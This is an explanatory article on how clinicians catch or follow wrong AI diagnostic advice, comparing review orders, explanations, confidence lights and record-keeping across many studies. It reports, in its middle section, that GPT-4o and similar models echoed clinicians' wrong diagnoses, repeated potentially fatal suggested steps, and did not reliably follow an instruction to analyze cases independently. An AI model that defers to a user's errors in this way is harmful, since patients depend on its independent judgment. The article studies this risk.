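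Better-written rationales made readers more likely to accept both wrong and correct suggestions. They raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 71% and lowered the odds of rejecting a correct one by 21%. If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 30% of correct ones, better rationales would lead them to accept about 42% of the wrong ones and reject about 25% of the correct ones. Assuming the two mistakes are equally harmful, the better writing would do more good than harm only when the model was right more than about 72% of the time. In this example, GPT-5 would be just above that threshold and GPT-4o far below it.

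AuntMinnie describes a case of each kind. In one, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumor in her chest wall, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the other, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers got it wrong at first, but all five chose the correct diagnosis after reading the model's rationale, which scored five out of five.

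However, the cases themselves may have misled readers, rather than the quality of the rationales. When the evidence resembles the wrong disease, that diagnosis is easier to argue for well, and readers are also more likely to make the same mistake without advice. To isolate the effect of rationale quality, researchers would have to randomly assign strong and weak rationales to the same wrong diagnosis.

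*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of explanation for an AI's diagnoses in experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by about 21%, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a wrong diagnosis came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

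Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. Song's results fit this interpretation. Greater expertise lowered a reader's odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%, roughly enough to offset the effect of a better rationale. Readers who were more confident in their own answers also had 20% lower odds of accepting one. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* likewise found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice.

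Wrong advice can mislead specialists too, particularly when it appears to have evidence behind it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw a language model's answer and passages from medical guidelines and a textbook cited to support it. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with the model than without it.

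In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. Physicians who had initially been wrong adopted the model's correct answer in 77% of cases when they saw support for it and in 34% when they didn't.

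Chanda and colleagues think that a citation about the right disease can make an answer look proven even when the cited passage doesn't establish it. The cause could also run the other way, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously. There were also only 23 instances. Even so, these physicians had already written down the right answer on their own, and 15 times they switched to a wrong one that seemed to have a source.

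Chanda's figure covers only physicians who started with the right answer, so it can be consistent with Xu's finding that physicians' average accuracy held steady. The average could stay level if some physicians abandoned correct answers while others happened to correct mistakes.

Reviewers who are not medical specialists may be easier to persuade. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on any AI advice. The two studies also used different tasks, so expertise may explain only part of the contrast. Xu's physicians deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own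 judgment.

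## Choosing when the expert sees the AI's answer

A hospital can set its software to withhold the AI's answer until its experts have formed their own judgment. Whether it should depends on how much the delay protects their judgment, how much time it takes, and how much good advice it causes them to miss.

### Four ways to arrange a review

In an AI-first review, the AI's answer is on the screen when the expert opens the case, as in any prefilled form. This adds no steps and usually saves the most time. But it does nothing to protect the expert's judgment, and the hospital never learns what the expert would have decided alone.

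In an AI-second review, the expert studies the case, records an answer, sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to change their own. This takes as long as a full unaided reading plus the time to compare the two answers, but the AI can't influence the expert's first reading, and the hospital can see how the expert responded to the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when the expert and the AI disagree and one of them is right. The expert can keep a right answer, change a right answer to the AI's wrong one, keep a wrong answer, or change a wrong answer to the AI's right one. When the expert's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the expert relied on the AI. An AI-first review has this problem in every case, because the expert doesn't record an answer before seeing the AI's.

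With AI on request, experts see the AI's answer only if they ask for it. Qazi's trial worked roughly this way. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier experiments in which people who had to ask for the AI's answer, or wait for it to load, relied on it less and performed better, but took longer. Providing answers only on request protects experts from unwanted advice, but it helps only when they suspect they need help, and a radiologist who has overlooked a tumor has no particular reason to ask.

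In the arrangement that usually takes the most staff time, the expert and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and a third person, the arbiter, settles disagreements. This keeps the expert's reading independent and prevents the expert from resolving a disagreement by quietly deferring to the AI. But the arbiter has to review every disagreement, and if the expert and the AI make the same mistake, nobody checks the case again.

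### Wrong grades before and after a first reading

Radiologists followed wrong AI advice even after recording a first answer in an experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart. They worked unaided in the first round, saw an AI's suggested grades in the second, and saw both grades and heatmaps in the third. The heatmaps colored the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category, on a scale like BI-RADS, without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports the results for those altered grades.

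| Order | What the researchers counted | AI grade only | AI grade and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Radiologist followed the wrong grade | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI-second | Radiologist abandoned a correct first reading for the wrong grade | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The 36.1% and 33.9% rates measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the order hardly matters. Some of the 65 errors in the AI-first group may have been the radiologists' own, since being off by one category is an ordinary mistake. The 61 errors in the AI-second group can't be explained that way, because in each one the radiologist had already recorded the correct answer.

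The AI-second rate may also understate how often radiologists abandoned correct answers. Six radiologists and 60 altered mammograms make 360 readings, or 180 for each order, so the rate apparently counts all 180 AI-second readings, including those in which the radiologist's first answer was already wrong. If 150 of the 180 first answers were correct, the radiologists abandoned 41% of them. The AI could therefore have influenced judgments that radiologists had already recorded as strongly as those they had not yet formed, or more strongly. The unaided round could supply the baseline needed to settle this.

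Recording an answer first keeps the AI from influencing the radiologist's first look at the image. But the radiologist still makes the final decision after seeing the AI's grade, and nothing in the procedure makes the first answer harder to give up. A radiologist who hesitated between two neighboring grades may also have had good reason to treat the AI as a second opinion, since the researchers had left 70% of its grades unaltered. These changes look more like taking bad advice than like anchoring, the term Pesapane and colleagues use, because anchoring would have kept the radiologists close to their own first answers.

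The two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong grade in 41.7% of AI-first cases and abandoned a correct reading in 38.3% of AI-second cases. For the two most experienced, the figures were 30.0% and 28.3%. With only two people in each group, one unusually trusting radiologist could account for the difference.

### How far to trust the heatmap result

Heatmaps appeared to halve both rates. On mammograms with unaltered grades, accuracy was also higher with the AI and heatmaps (90.1%) than without any help (86.2%). But the heatmap round came last, so the radiologists were seeing each mammogram for the third time and had already worked with the AI's grades once. In a statistical model that adjusted for other factors, the odds of following a wrong AI-first grade were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without them. That would correspond to a fall from 36.1% to about 24%, smaller than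 the observed fall to 17.8%.

The heatmaps may also have been unusually helpful because the researchers created the errors by changing the grade after the AI had analyzed the image. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it still reflected the original analysis and could have contradicted the false grade. When a real AI misreads a mammogram, the grade and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis, so the heatmap may make the mistake look better supported.

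The study took place at a single center, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. Its rates therefore can't be used to predict how often radiologists follow wrong advice in ordinary screening. But they show that experienced specialists will sometimes give up a correct answer they have already recorded.

### Radiologists who kept their first answers

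Fogliato and colleagues found almost the opposite. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the ones that disagreed with the AI.

The AI-first radiologists reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, and the AI-second radiologists reported 65%. Comparing findings just below and just above the threshold for a flag isolates the flag's influence better. The software displayed a confidence score for every finding but added a red flag only at 60% or above. The AI-first radiologists reported 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. The AI-second radiologists reported 25% and 40%.

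The AI-second radiologists had given nearly all of those answers before seeing any flags, so most of their 15-point rise must have come from the X-rays themselves. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group are therefore a fairer estimate of the flag's effect than the full 28. The effect was mostly limited to non-urgent findings. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of the critical findings the AI had flagged.

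Holding back the AI's answer had a drawback as well as a benefit. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the AI-second radiologists were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the AI-first group. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Taken at face value, AI-second would produce more correct answers overall only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and in this study it was wrong on 6% of findings. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the calculation treats a missed tumor and a false alarm as equally bad. But when an AI is usually right, a procedure that makes experts ignore it can easily add more errors than it prevents.

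The extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists, who averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a modest delay. The AI-second group found the AI useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they would have asked a colleague 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the AI-first group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, so people tend to disregard advice that arrives afterwards.

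That may explain part of the contrast with Pesapane's radiologists, who had only one grade to reconsider rather than a long list of findings. Doctors diagnosing difficult cases also seem fairly willing to reconsider. In Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, five junior endocrinologists diagnosed cases alone and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses, though they sometimes adopted wrong suggestions too. With results this varied, a hospital can't assume that its experts will keep their first answers or that they will correct the wrong ones.

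### When the AI copies the clinician

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a randomized trial with 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the physician's reasoning with its own.

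The AI-first group averaged 85%. The AI-second group averaged 75% on its first answers and 82% after seeing the AI's. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who stayed close to its answers would generally have scored well. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so the results can't show which order works better when the AI is wrong.

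AI-second cases took an average of 688 seconds, compared with 631 for AI-first cases, but this difference could have been due to chance. Six AI-second physicians had not followed the procedure. Without them, the gap widened to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant.

The extra time let the researchers record how the AI changed the physicians' answers. After the physicians saw its analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI may have similarly lowered some scores in the AI-first group, but the researchers couldn't count those cases because the physicians hadn't answered before seeing its analysis.

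In the trial's AI-second group, physicians pasted the case and their own answers into the system together. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. The researchers compared 29 AI analyses from each group with first answers from the AI-second physicians. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had received them, and in 3% when it had not.

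The AI could therefore have repeated a physician's wrong diagnosis and appeared to confirm it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When given a clinician's notes that omitted the correct diagnosis, 14 of the 21 became significantly less likely to include it in their own lists. GPT-4o included it 29.8 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, showed almost no drop when set to reason at length. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that expert clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

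Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered some of the lost accuracy. A hospital can avoid the problem more simply by running the AI on the case alone, so that its answer does not depend on the expert's, and hiding the result until the expert has recorded an answer.

### A separate reader and an arbiter

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. A case goes to arbitration when they disagree, and at some centers whenever either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI in place of the second human reader on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it. They looked at the images first, then saw the first reader's opinion and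 the AI's marks together.

The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months, so they knew about cancers that screening had not found at the time. Some caused symptoms before the next screening round, and others were found in that round.

| Cancers | Number | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
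| Found at this screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Found from symptoms before the next screening | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The "before" columns give the share of women whom at least one reader wanted to recall. For the cancers that screening had originally missed, that share was more than twice as high with the AI as second reader as without it. Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage, and the two arrangements ended up performing about equally. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%.

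The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, including 80 whose cancers the original screening had missed. Based on its reported sensitivity, the AI must have recalled roughly 105 women with such missed cancers, most of whom the first reader had not recalled. The arbiters therefore rejected about three-quarters of the AI's correct recalls in this group. They also rejected about three-quarters of its recalls of healthy women (2,307 of 3,124), so for the cancers where the AI could have helped most, arbitration barely distinguished its correct recalls from its false alarms.

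The arbiters' decisions were better than that suggests, because the AI sometimes flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong place. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the overruled cases. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so an arbiter who dismissed those marks had judged them correctly. But in 24 others, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbiters still decided against a recall.

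The arbiters knew which opinion came from the AI, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" it, so they may have given it less weight than a colleague's. They may also have compared the image with an earlier one, which the AI could not do, and seen no change. Telling these explanations apart would require hiding the source of each opinion, but the AI's boxes on the images revealed it.

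Studies that only simulate double reading can miss this loss. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI second reader raised sensitivity in simulated double reading without lowering specificity. Warren's results also looked promising before arbitration.

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Calculating directly from the published counts gives a saving closer to a third. Either saving depends on the fact that Britain already uses two readers per mammogram. At the center that arbitrated only disagreements, 2,158 of 23,019 cases needed arbitration. At that rate, a service with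 one reader per mammogram would need nearly 50% more reading time to add the same AI and arbitration.

### When each order is worth its cost

Showing the AI's answer first is reasonable when the AI is more accurate than its reviewers and its mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. It is a poor choice when the hospital relies on the expert as an independent check, because the expert's answer is no longer independent of the AI's.

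Judging by Everett's trial, AI-second adds about a minute or a minute and a half per case in diagnosis. The extra time is worthwhile while an AI system is new and nobody knows how often it misleads the staff, or when a single wrong approval could seriously harm a patient. The main benefit is a record of what experts answered before seeing the AI's answer, since neither Pesapane's nor Fogliato's results show convincingly that the order prevents many errors. Once the hospital knows how its experts respond to the AI, it could require them to answer first in only a sample of cases.

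For drafted text, a full AI-second review would require the clinician to write the note or message before seeing the AI's draft, which defeats the purpose of drafting. The clinician could instead record only the most important decision first, such as whether a patient who has written in needs to be seen today. The software could then flag any draft that conflicts with that decision. None of these experiments tested this compromise, but recording the decision should take only a few seconds.

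Showing the AI's answer only on request suits work in which experts can tell when they need help, such as diagnosing a rare disease. It suits screening poorly, because missed cancers are often in images that looked normal to the reader, who would have had little reason to ask for the AI's answer.

Separate readings are easiest to justify where a service already pays for two experts, or where a miss is serious enough to justify paying for an arbiter. They also need arbiters who can recognize when an AI finding is correct. Warren's arbiters saw boxes drawn on the mammogram with no score or explanation, so they had little basis for judging the AI's findings when a colleague's reading differed.

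## Choosing what to show with the AI's answer

Warren's arbiters might have recognized more of the AI's correct findings if they had seen more than a box on the image. A hospital can show its experts the AI's reasons, a signal of how reliable each answer is, or a clearer mark of what the AI found. It can also choose whether to keep the AI's answer in the patient's record. Any of these might help experts catch a wrong answer, but some can also make one more convincing.

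### Heatmaps and case details

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) varied how much explanation radiologists could see. The 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe, graded both breasts on 15 mammograms. The researchers had made up the AI's 30 suggestions, of which six were wrong by one BI-RADS category and two were wrong by two categories. One group could open only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both of these and a chart of how much features such as a mass's shape or the patient's age had supposedly influenced the AI.

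Across the whole study, the radiologists graded correctly 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups. But four other groups tested attitudes to AI, which left only about 13 of the 92 radiologists in each group, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The radiologists opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they could, compared with 83% for the heatmap, so the study can't show whether the chart would help someone who read it. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps in three colors, with green for tissue that the AI supposedly considered free of cancer, yellow for a low probability of cancer and red for a high one. Three colors allow only a coarse check on a five-point scale, so someone who inspects the right mass can still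 accept a grade that is one category too low.

Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test of 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and only to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* compared 13 medical studies of explanations, which improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

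### A heatmap that exposed the flaw

Heatmaps should be most useful when an AI relies on plainly irrelevant information. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), they saw two cases without AI and then six with it, including three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

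The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could have been due to chance, as Healthcare Dive reports.

Yet the heatmaps did reveal the bias. One heatmap in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* highlights the patient's bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. To benefit from it, a clinician had to know that the colors marked what the model had used, realize that bones are little help in diagnosing pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable.

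Even a clinician who worked all this out would have learned only that the AI's answer was based on the wrong evidence. An 80-year-old with fragile bones may still have pneumonia, so the clinician would have to diagnose the patient without the AI's help. At best, the heatmap could have brought clinicians back to the accuracy they had on their own.

### Reasons an expert can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful for a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI is asked whether there is a way through a maze. If it says only that there is, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If it also draws the path, the person can check far more quickly by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

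Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments, few of them medical, by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five with checkable explanations, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, they either did not or did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable when the results were already known, so the pattern needs to be tested on new experiments.

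In the maze, a path that runs into a wall is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Similarly, an AI that reports a normal scan gives the radiologist no finding to check, so explanations are likely to help more with false alarms than with missed disease.

This account fits the heatmap studies fairly well. In Rezazade Mehrizi's study, the colors showed roughly how suspicious each area was supposed to be, but most wrong grades were off by only one category. Jabbour's clinicians could see that the model had used the wrong evidence, but not whether the diagnosis was wrong. Pesapane's heatmaps may have worked better because they could conflict with the altered grade.

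An explanation may also expose one kind of error and leave another hidden. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists reviewed an AI that staged cancers (judged how far they had spread). One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. The type they trusted most earned their trust because it resembled clinical reasoning. A hospital that chose explanations by asking radiologists which they trusted would probably pick that type, whether or not it revealed the most errors.

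Reviewers can also check the AI's citations, which help them judge whether its answer is right. When most of the physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues thought at least one cited passage supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. The danger is the other 7.1%, where a passage seems to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues propose that software indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. Nobody has yet shown that a model can do this reliably, and a wrong "proves" label would make the problem worse.

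### Step-by-step reasoning

Written reasoning gives an expert more claims to check than a heatmap does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases in one of four ways. One group worked without AI. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a fourth saw a single diagnosis with its step-by-step reasoning.

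| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases where the AI's top diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| How often they followed a right top diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| How often they followed a wrong top diagnosis | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

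The ranges arise because the researchers counted cases separately according to whether the explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning. They did better partly because they accepted more of the right diagnoses, and partly because the model itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step. One more correct case in 20 can raise accuracy by up to five points, which could account for most of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups.

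The researchers tried to remove the model's advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still did better. But it showed no significant benefit in the cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

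The study is still mildly encouraging about written reasoning, which did not make wrong diagnoses noticeably more persuasive, whereas better-written rationales appeared to do so in Song's experiment. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians also seem to have read the reasoning before judging the answer. In 49 of the 50 cases where they rejected a model's reasoning as circular or invented, they ranked its final answer below first place. They still trusted some incorrect answers, as one would expect if the reasoning behind those answers looked sound.

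The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The list also failed on more cases than the other formats, and the wrong answers in those extra cases may have been more plausible. Showing every group the same wrong diagnosis, but in a different format for each group, would separate these effects.

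Radiologists rated the AI about equally helpful in all three formats, although their results differed. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Care to Explain?* that the type of explanation affected physicians' performance and trust even when they were unaware of it. Experts' preferences are therefore a poor guide, and hospitals need to compare formats by the errors experts make.

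### Confidence signals

An explanation gives reasons for an answer, while a confidence signal helps the expert judge how carefully to check it. The simplest signal is the AI's overall accuracy, such as "right in 85% of test cases". This may correct an expert's general impression of the system, but it is the same for every patient, so it doesn't help the expert find the wrong answers. Finding them requires a signal that varies from case to case.

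Qazi and colleagues combined both kinds of signal in their second randomized trial, from June 2026. The trial involved 72 physicians and six cases, and the AI's recommendations contained errors in three of the cases. Physicians who received the signals saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test) and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers built from three other models. The signals raised scores by 7.6 points. Because these physicians saw both signals together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain was due to the traffic light.

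The traffic light is a second AI opinion shown as a color. It can reveal that the models disagree, but it adds no new test result or observation of the patient. If all the models make the same error on a case, the light will be green for a wrong answer, and the physician will seem to have two reasons to accept it.

Whether the light does more good than harm depends on how many errors it flags and how much experts relax when it is green. Suppose experts catch half of the AI's errors without a light. With one, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green. The light must then flag more than about 57% of the errors to reduce the number that get through. If it flagged 40%, experts would catch only 38% of all errors, despite catching more of the flagged ones.

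A light may also flag more errors in a trial than in practice. In the first trial, the researchers planted the errors, so the three other models had no reason to make the same ones, and their disagreement would have exposed them. Real errors often come from a misleading case or a gap in what models learn, so other models may make them too. A hospital would need to test the light on real mistakes made by its own AI to find out how often it is green on a wrong answer.

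Red lights would probably be less reliable in practice as well. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. About 89% of red lights would mark a real error if half the AI's answers were wrong, as in the trial, but only about 30% would if 5% were wrong. Experts who find that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, which would shrink the gain seen in the trial.

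Qazi's result doesn't rule out a useful signal, and other research gives some support for one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 11 of 57 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and it lists confidence signals among the influences on that match. It also reports over-reliance where clinicians found explanations highly reassuring or worked under time pressure. A green light is meant to reassure, and busy clinicians have the most reason to skip the check when they see one.

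### Keeping the AI's answer on record

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether radiologists are more likely to follow a wrong AI answer when it will stay in the patient's file. Their radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, warranted a follow-up CT scan. After a session without AI, they read the same X-rays three more times, believing they were evaluating a different AI program each time. The researchers had in fact made up a single set of results with 12 errors, labeling four X-rays with cancer as normal and eight from healthy patients as abnormal.

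In one session, the radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI's results in the file, and in another they believed it would delete them. In the last session, they again believed it would keep the results, and the software also drew a box around any area the AI flagged as abnormal. Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had guessed that the study was about the radiologists' behavior.

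| | No AI | AI result kept | AI result deleted | AI result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The rise in errors with AI is much larger than the differences between the ways of presenting it. Even with the box, the presentation with the fewest misses, radiologists' miss rate for these cancers was 18 percentage points higher than without AI.

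Deleting the AI's result rather than keeping it reduced false alarms by 5.5 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. It also reduced misses by 6.3 points, but that could have been chance. Both differences are fragile because they amount to about two readings out of 40 and one out of 20.

Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists found it safer to agree with an AI whose answer was on record. This fits with the two radiologists in the aneurysm study who said they felt legally obliged to follow up an AI's alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect automation bias. The effect of accountability, which people usually expect to make reviewers more careful, presumably depends on what reviewers have to answer for. Disagreeing with the AI is risky for radiologists if the file shows only that they overruled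 it, while they are asked to justify agreeing with it only if the patient comes to harm.

Deleting the results would also destroy the evidence a hospital needs to learn how its experts respond to the AI. A hospital could instead keep the AI's answers in a separate quality log and require experts to give a brief reason both when they agree with the AI and when they disagree. It is uncertain whether this would reassure radiologists, because a patient's lawyer might be able to obtain the log and the experiment could not reproduce a real threat of legal action.

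Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the box session, which is odd because the AI had called these X-rays normal and the software drew no boxes on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. That is possible, but the box session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each X-ray for the fourth time. They may have become better at reading this set, although the sessions were more than three months apart on average.

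The box did appear on false alarms, but its benefit there could have been due to chance. A box should help most in these cases, because it shows the radiologist exactly what to inspect and reject. The effects would have been easier to separate if the study had included a session with both boxes and deleted results, and had randomized the order of all the sessions. For now, a box is worth including because it takes very little to add and makes a positive finding quicker to check, but a hospital shouldn't count on it to prevent missed cancers.

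### Warnings and training

Telling experts that the AI makes mistakes is cheaper than redesigning the software. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Warnings made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The researchers invented the tissue images, the syndromes and the AI so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect the results. The findings are therefore hard to apply to specialists, because participants had no clinical experience of the task to check the AI's answer against.

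Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tried something similar with radiologists. Before grading the mammograms, one group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, another watched one about its weaknesses, a third watched one about both, and a fourth watched none. The videos made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors, though the groups were again small. Telling Lyell's students to double-check had not protected them either.

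Like a general accuracy figure, a general warning is limited because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. An expert who takes it seriously can check every case more thoroughly, which takes time, or trust every answer a little less, which means rejecting more correct ones. In Rezazade Mehrizi's study, radiologists who opened a wrong suggestion but still chose the correct grade spent an average of 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 79 seconds overall. The extra time may reflect harder cases as well as better checking. Even so, a hospital should expect little benefit from warning its experts if it doesn't give them time to act on the warning.

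Training could go further by teaching experts which mistakes a particular system tends to make. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, recommend training for radiologists along with explainable AI, but they tested neither. Qazi's first trial can't show whether training helps, because every physician in it had received some.

To measure the benefit of training, researchers would need to assign experts to it at random, then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong AI answers. They would need to count both the wrong answers that trained experts catch and the correct ones they reject, because experts who distrust an AI may overrule it too often, as the readers in Aachen seem to have done.

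## Testing whether expert review catches errors

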